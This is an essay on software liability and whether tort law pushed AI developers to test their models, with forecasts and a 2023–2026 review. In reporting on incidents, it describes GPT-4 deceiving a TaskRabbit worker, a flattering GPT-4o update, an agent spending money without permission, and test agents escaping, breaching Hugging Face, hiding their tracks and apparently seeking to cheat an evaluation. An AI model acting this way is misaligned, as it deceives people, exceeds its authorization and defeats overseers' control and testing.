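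Microsoft was the first company in the Atlantic Council's sample. In 2002 it settled charges that it had misrepresented how it protected customers' data, and agreed to a written security programme that included regular tests or monitoring of its safeguards. Gates's memo came out the same year, so the investigation may have added to the pressure on Microsoft, but it cannot explain why the .NET team had stopped work in October 2001 to look for bugs.

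### Selling to the government

The US government buys mostly ordinary commercial software, so its purchasing rules can affect what everyone else uses. In May 2021 President Biden ordered agencies to require their software suppliers to attest that they follow secure development practices. The practices come from a National Institute of Standards and Technology framework that calls for vendors to review and test their code but lets them choose the tools and the amount of testing. According to Law360's *3 Cybersecurity Takeaways From White House Tech Report*, agencies were to stop using software from developers who had not signed the attestation, starting within three or six months.

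Lipner prefers this system to lawsuits because the government can audit a supplier when a pattern of flaws suggests it is not doing what it promised. He criticises the attestation form for leaving out threat modelling, which his former team at Microsoft considered its most valuable step. The system still depends partly on the courts, because a supplier that signs a false statement could lose its contracts and also owe penalties under the False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the government. Those penalties are for lying about testing, and they apply even if no customer has suffered a loss.

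An administration can undo purchasing rules without asking Congress. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the general requirement and let each agency decide whether to ask for attestations.

Private customers can make similar demands, as General Electric did, but only if they are large enough for the vendor to fear losing them. Microsoft could not ignore the companies that ran their websites on its program, but the plumbing firm's choice of accounting package would not have mattered to it.

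### Why insurers did not demand testing

Insurers sometimes make their customers safer. A fire insurer may refuse to cover a warehouse without sprinklers, because it will have to pay if the building burns. Software companies can buy technology errors and omissions insurance, which covers claims over errors in their products, so their insurers might have insisted on better testing.

Woods (2024), in *Software Liability and Insurance*, argues that insurance has mostly shielded vendors. An insured vendor can pass the cost of a claim to its insurer without changing how it writes software. Its customers often buy cyber insurance, which pays for their lost income, investigations and ransoms after an attack. The customer's insurer could then try to recover the money from the vendor whose flaw let the attackers in, which is called subrogation. But many software licences forbid this, and others cap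 the vendor's liability at the fees it received.

Woods's main example is a lawsuit against Accellion, which sold a program for transferring files. After attackers struck a customer, the customer's insurer sued Accellion to recover a $2 million ransom and $375,000 in expenses and legal fees. Accellion replied that it owed no more than the roughly $42,000 the customer had paid for the service. The two sides settled, and neither paid the other.

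A vendor's insurer therefore expects few large claims, charges a low premium and has little reason to spend money inspecting the vendor's testing. Customers bear the cost of bad code through their own cyber insurance premiums. On this account, insurance did little to encourage testing because liability was weak, and it might do more if courts began to award damages. Woods writes, however, that insurers give such incentives only in some markets, and that researchers still need to study whether technology cover changes vendors' security practices.

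Woods proposes a law that would void the licence terms that prevent subrogation. Insurers have lawyers, money and records of which products their customers were using when they were attacked, so they would be stronger opponents for a vendor than a small business would. Insurers would also profit from the change, and Woods works for a cyber insurer, Coalition, as well as for the University of Edinburgh.

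### What companies still did not test

Memory errors such as the buffer overflow still account for about 70 percent of the vulnerabilities reported in major products, according to a US government report that Lipner cites. Programmers have known about these errors for fifty years. Poor testing only partly explains why they persist, because the tools miss some errors and replacing tens of millions of lines of old code takes years.

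Other failures are harder to excuse. The FTC has cited companies in nine cases for leaving themselves open to SQL injection, a trick in which an attacker types database commands into a box on a website. In one of the earliest cases, against the clothing company Guess, the FTC said that experts had been warning about such attacks since at least 1997. The most recent case was in 2023. In 2024 CrowdStrike sent out its apparently untested update.

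Companies have also paid outsiders to find bugs after release. Microsoft says it has given researchers more than $40 million since 2011. *Realigning Incentives to Build Better Software* (2025) argues that such schemes treat the symptoms, and that the coding standards that might prevent many of the bugs are not enforced. Security expert Bruce Schneier told CyberScoop that "the economic incentives are all wrong", because spending on security lowers a company's earnings.

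### Regulation, danger or liability?

Software that can kill people gets more testing before release than office software, and its makers are also easier to sue. After a plane crash, federal agencies investigate, victims' families have strong legal claims, and passengers may avoid the airline. Each of these gives the manufacturer a reason to test, so simply comparing aircraft software with accounting software cannot show which matters most.

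Cars offer a partial comparison with aircraft. Carmakers have faced product liability for injuries since the 1960s, but they certify their own compliance with federal safety standards, so no regulator had to approve Toyota's code before sale. Those standards also do not say how to test software. If liability alone were enough to produce testing like aviation's, car software should have looked more like aircraft software.

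Some medical devices face strict regulation but weak liability. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law blocks most state lawsuits over the design of a device that has passed the FDA's full approval process. Makers of pacemakers and similar implants have faced less risk of jury verdicts since then, but they still have to validate their software to get approval. This suggests that regulation can keep companies testing when liability is weak, although it does not show that they test as well as they would if patients could also sue.

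Both comparisons are imperfect. Carmakers sell far more vehicles than Boeing does, at far lower prices, so aviation-style testing would be a heavier cost for them, and patients can still sue over an implant that departs from the approved design. But both comparisons suggest that direct rules influence testing before release more than liability does. Liability seems to have had more effect once a company knew about a fault, as General Motors and Edwards found when they faced juries.

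Pressure from customers moved Microsoft to act. It worked partly because the worms did visible damage, newspapers named the product responsible, and large customers could switch to a rival. The people whose records were in MOVEit had no such leverage. Microsoft could also afford to stop work on its main product for two months, which few of its competitors could have done.

That pressure also faded. In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into the email accounts of senior US officials through Microsoft's online service. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, concluded the following spring that the intrusion had been preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. In May 2024 the chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority, the same instruction Gates had given 22 years earlier.

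## What did this record predict for frontier AI developers?

In early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, no American court had decided whether a company could owe damages for what a general-purpose chatbot told someone, so anyone forecasting the effect of lawsuits had to reason from other products. The record for those products pointed to weak pressure on AI developers, arriving years after the first injuries. That pressure would push developers to fix whatever had hurt their users more than to check in advance what criminals could do with a model. How weak it looked depended on which past cases the forecaster counted.

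### Four reference classes

The table compares four reference classes, using only cases from before spring 2023.

| Reference class | Size of payments | Timing | Kind of pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freestanding software, such as accounting programs | Usually no more than the licence fee | Little change in forty years | Angry customers, mostly after a failure |
| Online platforms, such as Snapchat | Very little for injuries | Two families got a design claim past Section 230 in 2021, 25 years after Congress passed it | Legal fees, then demands to remove a dangerous feature |
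| Embedded software, such as the code in cars and heart monitors | Verdicts of about $3 million to $40 million | Roughly four to six years from injury to verdict | Compensation for injuries, plus punitive damages for staying silent about a known fault |
| New consumer products in general | From $65,000 for one power-tool injury to more than $10 billion over Roundup | 47 years from a duty to test car parts (1916) to strict liability (1963) | Reasons to test, redesign and warn, and sometimes to leave the market |

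Freestanding software was the closest match for ChatGPT and its contract, since OpenAI offered the product over the internet on standard licence terms. No published verdict appeared to have held the maker of such software strictly liable for an injury. But if few people had sued, the absence of a verdict was weak evidence about the next case. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of attempts. It would give the next plaintiff a 1 in 22 chance, or about 5 percent, if twenty injured people had sued and all had lost, and a 1 in 5 chance if only three had. Nobody seems to have counted these lawsuits, so a forecaster could not tell which figure was closer.

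Like chatbots, online platforms had millions of daily users, some of whom said the platforms had damaged their health. But much of the platforms' protection from liability came from a statute about content posted by other people. In cases where embedded software had injured people directly, Paramjit Singh's family waited four years for a verdict against Edwards, and Jean Bookout waited six for hers against Toyota. At that pace, a person injured by a chatbot in 2023 could expect a verdict between 2027 and 2029.

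New consumer products are the broadest class and the most alarming for a manufacturer, partly because people think of examples like cars and weedkillers, which are memorable because lawyers won so much money over them. Most new products never lead to a famous lawsuit.

### A worked example

A company that wants to know whether testing would pay can start with a formula:

expected payment = loss × chance of a suit × chance of surviving dismissal × chance of being paid

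Each probability assumes the victims have succeeded at the earlier steps. The figures that follow are illustrative because nobody has measured them for AI.

Suppose a model causes $100 million of purely financial loss, and the chance that the victims sue is 0.5. The economic loss rule and the licence leave their suit a 0.05 chance of surviving dismissal. If it survives, they have a 0.3 chance of being paid. The developer's expected payment is $100 million × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.3, or $0.75 million. If the model had instead caused $100 million of bodily injury, the chance of surviving dismissal might be 0.6, which would raise the expected payment to $9 million.

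If a $2 million testing programme halved the harm, it would save the developer $375,000 where the harm was financial and $4.5 million where it was physical injury. A developer that cared only about lawsuits would therefore pay for tests that prevented injuries and skip those that prevented financial losses, although either set would spare the victims $50 million in harm.

With these figures, the programme pays for itself once a claim's chance of surviving dismissal passes about 27 percent. A forecaster might think a judge is 60 percent likely to treat a chatbot injury like a claim over office software, with a 5 percent chance of survival, and 40 percent likely to treat it like an injury from a machine, with a 60 percent chance. The claim's overall chance would then be 27 percent, so the developer would roughly break even. A small change in how likely the forecaster thought each comparison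 was would decide whether testing was worth the money.

Delay and uncertainty both weaken the incentive. At an interest rate of 10 percent, a saving of $4.5 million six years from now is worth about $2.5 million today. The example also treats the accident as certain. If the probability were one in ten, the expected saving in the injury case would fall to $450,000 and the programme would lose money. The formula leaves out legal fees, punitive damages and bad publicity, which strengthen the incentive.

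Ball (2025) writes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that juries have awarded very different sums for similar harms. He also contrasts the high legal costs of tort cases with the federal scheme for vaccine injuries, which delivers an estimated 85 percent of its money to victims. High legal costs make small claims less worth bringing and so lower the chance of a suit, though they do not reduce a developer's bill.

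### How AI differs from older software

Unlike an accounting program, a chatbot can talk someone out of seeing a doctor. It discusses illness, drugs and suicide with people who may be in trouble, so a forecaster could expect claims for bodily injury, which the economic loss rule does not bar. But courts had rejected the claims over the mushroom book and *Mortal Kombat*. Section 230 was likely to protect a developer less than it protects a platform, since the developer's own model composes the answers.

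Developers were also starting to build agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user with little supervision. An agent can harm people who have never accepted the developer's terms. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a user who tells a model to make money, and the model hacks into bank accounts to do it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) gives a milder real-life example, in which OpenAI's agent Operator reportedly spent someone's money without permission.

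Finally, several of the defendants were rich. Google and Meta could pay almost any ordinary judgment, which makes a lawyer more willing to take a case. *lawai research notes i*, a set of notes on a personal website, cites a RAND finding that injured people and their lawyers are more likely to pursue wealthy defendants. The notes suggest that people harmed by AI will therefore sue the model's developer when the small firm that built an app on the model cannot pay.

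Three other features of AI favour developers.

The first is causation. A victim has to show that the developer's carelessness, and not just its model, caused the injury. If a chatbot gives a man dangerous medical advice and the developer had skipped some safety tests, he must show that those tests would have prevented the advice. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours stricter rules for AI, thinks this will often defeat victims, because nobody can trace a model's answer through its inner workings. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, replies that judges have often relaxed the requirement when it would defeat a whole group of deserving claims. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain decided not to turn back for a crew member who had gone overboard and was last seen more than five hours earlier. Nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but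 the court ordered full damages.

Ramakrishnan's examples were available in 2023, but so was *Graves*, in which parents whose baby had died lost because their experts could not rule out other explanations. Courts seem most generous on causation when the carelessness is obvious. With AI it often won't be, because outsiders know little about how frontier developers work (*Catastrophic Liability*, 2025).

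Misuse by strangers is another difficulty for victims who sue. According to the key findings of RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 primer that Ramakrishnan wrote with Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, many of the feared kinds of misuse are new and have never happened, so a court may find them harder to call foreseeable (reprinted in barnoldlaw's *AI Liability*, 2024). Victims may also struggle to identify the model. Ramakrishnan points out that a company that runs a model on its own servers can log what users do with it, while one that publishes the model for anyone to download cannot. Publishing a model, the riskier kind of release, therefore leaves less evidence.

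Purely financial harm remains the hardest kind to recover for. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that malfunctions and defrauds a customer because its developer was careless. Under present negligence law, the customer probably has no claim against the developer, because the developer owes no duty of care over that kind of loss. Ramakrishnan proposes that judges recognise a duty not to carelessly release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. Judges could do this without a new statute, but the economic loss rule had changed slowly, so a forecaster had little reason to expect it soon.

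### The forecast in early 2023

A forecaster who took these differences into account should have expected injury claims over chatbots to do better than claims over office software, and financial claims to do about as badly. If three injured people had sued, each with a 27 percent chance of surviving dismissal, the chance that at least one survived would have been about 61 percent. Real cases influence one another, so this estimate is rough, but a forecaster could reasonably have put the odds of at least one claim surviving by the end of 2026 at better than even.

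A verdict by then was much less likely. Given the delays in the Edwards and Toyota cases, a forecaster might have estimated about a one-in-ten chance that a frontier developer would lose a trial over a chatbot injury before 2027. Settlements were more likely, since a rich defendant facing a sympathetic family has good reason to avoid a jury.

Customers and regulators had done more than lawsuits to make older software companies test, so the forecaster should also have expected lawsuits to explain only a small part of whatever testing AI developers did.

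Anyone reconstructing this forecast now knows how events turned out and could easily shift the numbers towards the right answer. The numbers rest on rough judgements about a few old cases, and another careful person could have doubled or halved them.

### Losses larger than the company

The formula fails for catastrophes because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected harm is $1 billion. But if the victims can reach only $50 billion of the developer's assets, its expected payment is at most $50 million, and in practice lower, because the victims still have to sue and win. A $100 million programme that halved the risk would prevent $500 million of expected harm but save the developer at most $25 million.

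Insurance might increase the amount victims can collect, but EconoFact reports that insurers lack reliable data on AI incidents and fear the costs could be extremely high.

Ramakrishnan describes a developer with $5 billion in assets that could cause a $200 billion disaster and can buy one of three safety programmes. The last two columns of the table show what follows from his figures, first for a developer that must pay for any disaster up to the limit of its assets and then for everyone.

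| Programme | Price | Remaining chance of disaster | Price plus developer's expected payment | Price plus all expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the developer would minimise its own costs by buying the basic programme, although the comprehensive one is far better for everyone else. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives a better incentive, because a developer that takes enough care may owe nothing. His figures support this for the advanced programme but not for the comprehensive one. If a court accepted the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer would spend $50 million and face no liability, which is cheaper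 than $60 million. But even a guarantee of winning every lawsuit would be worth no more than $100 million to this developer, so it would not spend $200 million on the comprehensive programme.

Ramakrishnan adds that liability can make a failing company more reckless. A developer that has already caused a ruinous accident might release something riskier while the lawsuits continue, hoping to earn enough to survive them.

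Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of catastrophes before they happen. In *Your AI Breaks It?* he imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and manipulates people into taking part. Some of them suffer terrible side effects, and the company can afford to compensate them. But the case also shows that the system deceives people, and a more cunning one might have waited for a chance to do something much worse. Weil would let the court add punitive damages for that risk.

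The idea works only if such near misses are much more common than disasters. For the $1 trillion loss, a developer with $50 billion in assets would face the full expected cost only if near misses were at least 20 times as common, and at exactly 20 times, each award would have to take everything it owned. If there were 1,000 near misses for each disaster, awards of $1 billion would be enough. Weil concedes that if there were only ten for each disaster, punitive damages would probably not make developers guard against the most extreme risks.

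American judges also have limited freedom to do this. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. The drug company in Weil's example might owe its victims $10 million, so its punitive award would normally stay below $100 million. A forecaster in 2023 could therefore expect lawsuits to add very little to developers' caution about catastrophes.

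### Does the law already reach AI developers?

The writers who have since applied tort law to AI disagree about how much of the software industry's protection AI developers will keep.

Dean Ball writes on Hyperdimensional that software's "liability wall" is cracking. His examples include Apple, which paid hundreds of millions of dollars in settlements and fines over its iPhone battery-management software, and Snap, which he says a court found liable for its speed filter. A forecaster could have known about both in early 2023, but they are weaker evidence than Ball suggests. Apple made the phone as well as the code, and the Ninth Circuit had only let the families' lawsuit against Snap proceed.

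Ball would keep the protection for ordinary software but doubts that it should last for AI. He suggests that AI systems could negotiate contracts for their users that divide the risk and compensate bystanders, and that participating developers should be protected from tort claims. A reader objected in the comments that the hard cases involve strangers who have no contract with anyone. That is a good objection, because bystanders have no say in terms that others negotiate. Ball's *Framework* would protect developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse in exchange for something closer to testing. A developer would have to satisfy a private body, overseen by the government, that it met a higher standard of care.

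Van der Merwe and colleagues and the RAND primer argue, by contrast, that AI developers never had general protection from liability, because the ordinary duty of care already covers them. Suppose researchers ask a new model to write a worm, and the worm escapes from their test computers and damages machines around the world. The developer could be liable for negligence even though it had not sold anything. Product liability would probably not apply, because it depends on the sale or distribution of a product.

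The primer describes the law accurately but doesn't say how often victims will win. It covers large-scale damage, where exposure is greatest, and acknowledges that outcomes could differ widely between states. Its most useful finding for a forecaster is that courts judge carelessness partly by an industry's usual practice, so each developer that adopts a safety test makes it riskier for the others to skip it. The primer therefore advises developers who care about safety to publicise their methods. A few careful companies could increase the weak pressure that liability puts on the rest.

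But Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that developers that wrongly believe their models are safe will worry least about lawsuits, and may release the most.

Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, argues that courts should examine how carefully people built a system, not only the system's features. Under the ordinary standard of care, a court can find that a whole industry has been careless. Under the professional standard, which applies to doctors and lawyers, a defendant is generally not liable if it followed an established professional practice, even a minority one. Choi thinks the professional standard may suit AI better while methods are changing quickly.

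That choice would have mattered a lot in 2023. Tests for dangerous abilities were new research, and Choi says even the ordinary standard does not require developers to adopt cutting-edge methods that are not well established. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology published a framework for managing AI risks, but it left the choice of measures and thresholds to "human judgment". A professional standard would have required even less of developers, because they had hardly any established practice to depart from. Choi's approach would probably become more demanding as the few companies at the frontier settled on common methods, which he considers more likely in AI than it has been in software generally.

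### Weil's case for strict liability

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) thinks courts ask the wrong question in negligence cases. If a man runs somebody over in his SUV, the court asks whether he was speeding or texting, not whether he needed such a big car. Weil expects judges to examine a developer's precautions in the same narrow way and to ignore the decision to release a model that nobody fully understands. He would apply strict liability to frontier AI development, as courts do to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. He also discusses requiring developers to carry liability insurance. Van der Merwe and colleagues gave tort law a supporting role, and Weil later replied to them in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024).

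Ramakrishnan answers that a decision to release something can itself be negligent. In 2014 Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too dangerous for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan doubts that a jury would sympathise with a developer that said its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to prevent, since that would be a reason not to release the model.

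Ramakrishnan has the stronger argument about the law, but Weil may still be right about what happens in practice. A jury can easily understand that a company skipped a standard test. It is much harder to persuade a jury that a developer should have kept its model off the market even though it ran all the usual tests.

Courts were unlikely to adopt Weil's rule. They usually reserve strict liability for uncommon activities whose danger doesn't come from someone else's misuse, which excludes selling guns. Frontier development was uncommon in 2023, but Ramakrishnan expects dangerous AI abilities to spread to many more developers, which would weaken the comparison with keeping tigers. Legislatures could also impose strict liability, and some proposals are narrower than Weil's. Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) would apply it to only some AI harms and might relax the rules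 for technologies that prove safer, such as future self-driving cars.

### Could lawsuits discourage testing?

Ramakrishnan extends the worry that liability can make developers less willing to look for danger. Records of an investigation can show that the company knew its model could cause the harm, and that knowledge can lead to punitive damages, as it did for Edwards.

Companies in other industries have the same motive to avoid discovering their products' dangers, but regulators often require them to test or report. Ramakrishnan notes that frontier AI has no comparable system, and that society relies on developers to discover dangers that few outsiders have the expertise to study. He thinks strict liability would not solve the problem, because evidence of what a developer knew would still increase the damages.

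The worked example shows how this could cancel the developer's financial benefit from testing. The $2 million programme halved the harm from injuries and cut the expected payment from $9 million to $4.5 million. If the test records also doubled the victims' chance of being paid, from 0.3 to 0.6, the expected payment would return to $9 million, leaving the developer $2 million worse off than without testing. If juries instead took the records as evidence that the developer had been careful, and the chance fell to 0.2, the expected payment would fall to $3 million.

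Which of these happens depends largely on what the developer does with a bad result. The record helps the developer's defence if it fixes the problem, but is the victim's best evidence if it releases the model anyway. Liability is therefore most likely to discourage tests for dangers that a developer does not know how to fix. Ramakrishnan's main examples, models that escape human control or help to make biological weapons, are among the dangers that developers understand least.

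Liability also gives developers some reason to test. Ramakrishnan points out that under negligence a company's lawyers can tell its managers that matching the best testing in the industry may protect it from ruin. Skipping tests also leaves evidence that plaintiffs can use. Families suing OpenAI have since alleged that it squeezed months of planned safety checks into a week. The risk of such an allegation gives a developer reason to run the tests that people expect, but not to invent new ones.

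Legislatures could change these incentives. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest requiring developers to investigate and document risks, and treating that work as evidence of care. Ramakrishnan considers making directors personally liable after a catastrophe, and awarding extra damages against developers that do not employ independent investigators or that fail to discover and disclose the harm they cause. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) recommends disclosure programmes and legal protection for researchers.

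Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability would be enough. He wants laws that require frontier developers to investigate the risks of their models, and independent experts or officials with the power to check that they do. Congress had ignored two decades of proposals on software liability, so a forecaster in early 2023 would not have counted on getting either soon.

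## How has that forecast fared since 2023?

In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's public release, OpenAI began asking outside experts to look for dangerous behaviour in GPT-4. More than fifty took part. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether an early version could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and found that it was bad at this. In one test the model persuaded a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have poor eyesight. OpenAI described the tests in a "system card", a safety report it published with the model in March 2023, nineteen months before Megan Garcia sued over her son's death.

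That order of events fits the forecast that lawsuits would explain only a small part of AI developers' testing. But it shows only that tort law did not start the testing. Lawsuits may have shaped it later, or may do so in future.

### Testing before the first injury suits

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House they would test new models before release for risks such as help with hacking or biological weapons. In September Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards as tests showed a model becoming more dangerous, and a pause in training if the safeguards were not ready. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to say what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level.

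| Date | Tests, policies and rules | Lawsuits over harm |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI publishes the GPT-4 system card | |
| June 2023 | | Mark Walters sues OpenAI for defamation |
| July 2023 | Seven companies make promises to the White House | |
| September 2023 | Anthropic adopts its first scaling policy | |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework | |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign the Seoul commitments | |
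| October 2024 | | Garcia sues Character Technologies and Google |
| May 2025 | OpenAI adds tests for flattery | Garcia's main claims survive dismissal; Walters loses |
| August 2025 | EU testing duties begin for the largest models | Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI |
| October 2025 | OpenAI adds mental health tests | |
| January 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect | Garcia settles |
| June 2026 | | Florida sues OpenAI |
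| October 2026 | | Eight more states sue OpenAI |

Walters, a radio host in Georgia, was the first of these plaintiffs. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation, which is a tort, but only after the GPT-4 tests. A suit over false statements about a person also gives a developer little reason to test whether its model can copy itself.

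Dates alone cannot show whether fear of lawsuits led companies to test, because a company that fears lawsuits should test before anyone sues. The companies' own explanations help. No company gave lawsuits as its reason in any of the four documents that began this testing (the GPT-4 system card, the White House promises, Anthropic's policy and the Seoul commitments). OpenAI wanted to understand the risks of releasing GPT-4. The seven companies told the White House that testing was essential for successful products, public confidence and national security. Anthropic wanted to prevent catastrophes and hoped its policy would lead rivals to compete on safety. In a more recent account of its methods, Anthropic lists tests for deception, for tricks that get round a model's safeguards, and for misuse such as fraud, and it again describes them in terms of what the model might do.

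This silence is weak evidence, as it was in Bill Gates's memo. Van der Merwe and colleagues provide better evidence because they wanted tort law to do more and had no reason to play down its influence. They wrote in 2024 that several companies had already started testing for dangerous capabilities and that common safety practices were emerging. They wanted the law to stop careless companies from falling behind on safety and causing others to do the same.

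AI companies intended their promises to the White House to last until regulations covered much the same issues. In October 2023, President Biden ered developers of the largest models to report their test results to the government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the companies continued to test their models.

There is strong evidence that tort law did not start the testing of whether AI models could escape human control. A general fear of being sued may have helped the people who wanted these tests get a budget, but it cannot have been the main reason for them, because loss of control had never led to a lawsuit.

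### What changed after families sued

Tests of how ChatGPT treats distressed users have a different history. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people and endorsed their worst ideas. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update anyway. It withdrew the update within days, after users complained but before anyone had sued the company over a death. OpenAI said it would add a test for flattery and treat problems of this kind as a reason to delay a release.

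Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. OpenAI introduced parental controls the next month. In October it added emotional reliance on the chatbot and other mental health emergencies to its standard tests for future models, which already covered suicide and self-harm. Character Technologies went further in November by barring under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters, citing news reports and questions from regulators.

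The lawsuits' effect on testing is hard to separate from that of other events that autumn. Newspapers covered the Raine case heavily, the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from companies that run companion chatbots, and California passed a law on those chatbots. But much of what the newspapers reported came from the lawsuit, including the family's account of what ChatGPT had told their son. So I think it is too strong to say that tort law has not shaped testing.

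The forecast predicted this pattern, in which developers would fix whatever had hurt their users and do less about strangers' crimes. Its estimates have mostly held up too. It gave better than even odds that a chatbot injury claim would survive dismissal by the end of 2026, and Garcia's did. It gave a one in ten chance that a frontier developer would lose a trial over such an injury before 2027, and as of November 2026 none appears to have. It also rated settlements as more likely than verdicts, and Garcia's case settled.

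The forecast did worse on the number of lawsuits. Its estimate of a 61 percent chance of at least one suit surviving assumed three injured plaintiffs. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June 2026 more than 20 suits were pending against OpenAI alone. With 20 plaintiffs, each with the same 27 percent chance, the estimate would have been above 99 percent, although the cases are too alike for that calculation to mean much. Few people ever sued over office software, so a forecast based on it would have badly underestimated the number of suits.

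Claims over purely financial harm have been less of a threat to developers, with the large exception of copyright. Mondaq describes an Illinois suit in which the insurer Nippon Life wants OpenAI to cover its losses from a litigant's meritless, AI-assisted court filings. The economic loss rule usually excludes that kind of loss. In copyright, Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books, about $3,000 a book. Copyright law lets a judge or jury award a sum for each work, so the authors did not need to prove their losses, the step at which many software plaintiffs fail.

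### Signs that developers fear liability

Developers have lobbied over liability, which suggests they don't consider it negligible. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and undergo audits, and let the state's attorney general sue them. OpenAI opposed it and argued that Congress should make such rules. Anthropic asked for changes that would remove most penalties for companies that had not yet harmed anyone and hold developers liable for catastrophes they caused, with the quality of a developer's safety plan counting as evidence of whether it had taken reasonable care. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

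Anthropic's proposal is the best evidence that a frontier developer thought liability could motivate safety work. But a company might also propose this if it preferred the risk of paying damages later to a certain obligation now. In April 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI was backing an Illinois bill to limit developers' liability for mass deaths and financial disasters. The bill would protect only developers that published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly.

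Anthropic warned investors about liability in the registration document for its first public share offering, filed on 26 October 2026. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic told investors that people could sue it over harm its models cause, and that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. It also said that AI agents acting for users could lead to large and unpredictable claims, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*.

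*Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) also reports that Anthropic has promised some partners uncapped indemnities and that its insurance did not fully cover the copyright settlement. A licence that caps customers' claims does not limit either liability.

Lawyers list nearly every risk in an IPO filing because shareholders can sue a company that leaves out a serious one, so these warnings are weaker evidence than they look. The passages about safety work are more informative. Anthropic lists safety incidents, intervention by regulators and damage to its reputation as consequences of models improving too fast for adequate safeguards, but it does not list lawsuits there. It also warned that extra safety testing could affect its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance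 Capacity* (2026). By its own account, then, competition discourages testing, while regulators and public opinion encourage it.

Insurers are also worried. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Few policies contain these exclusions so far, and most of those policies belong to ordinary businesses that use AI, not to the developers. An insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to inspect it, so exclusions alone will not produce testing. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* predicts that AI will follow cyber risk, where insurers first paid under general policies, then excluded the losses and finally sold separate cover. A separate policy could come with an inspection. But some of the new AI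 policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain, which on a strict reading could exclude any large language model.

Lawyers are telling companies to keep records. The Mondaq article advises companies to document their tests, the risks they found and the trade-offs they made at the time, because those records become central to a defence. This advice is the opposite of the feared effect, which is that liability discourages companies from looking for risks. But outsiders don't know what developers' lawyers say in private about recording a danger that the company has not fixed.

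Tort law, along with newspapers and regulators, has probably shaped the tests that protect users from self-harm and dependence. But there is still no sign that a lawsuit, or the fear of a particular one, led a developer to add or change a test of whether a model can help build weapons or hack a bank.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's own testing caused the harm. The company was measuring how well agents running on two of its models could hack when the agents escaped onto the open internet. About 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others, and tried to cover their tracks. They were apparently looking for a way to cheat on the test.

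Hugging Face had never agreed to bear this risk, and it could identify who had done the damage, which victims of AI misuse often cannot. Few plaintiffs would be better placed to sue, but it did not. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said it lacked the time and resources for a legal fight and asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing instead, according to Playtech.ro's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*, a Romanian report that draws on Politico.

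On 29 September Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's unfair competition law, alleging that the agents had broken the state's ban on unauthorised computer access. LASST does not claim that the agents attacked it, but says it had to divert resources from its usual work to educate regulators and the public about the incident, as The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports. That may be enough to bring the case, because in 2023 California's highest court let a doctors' association that had diverted staff time sue an insurer under the same law.

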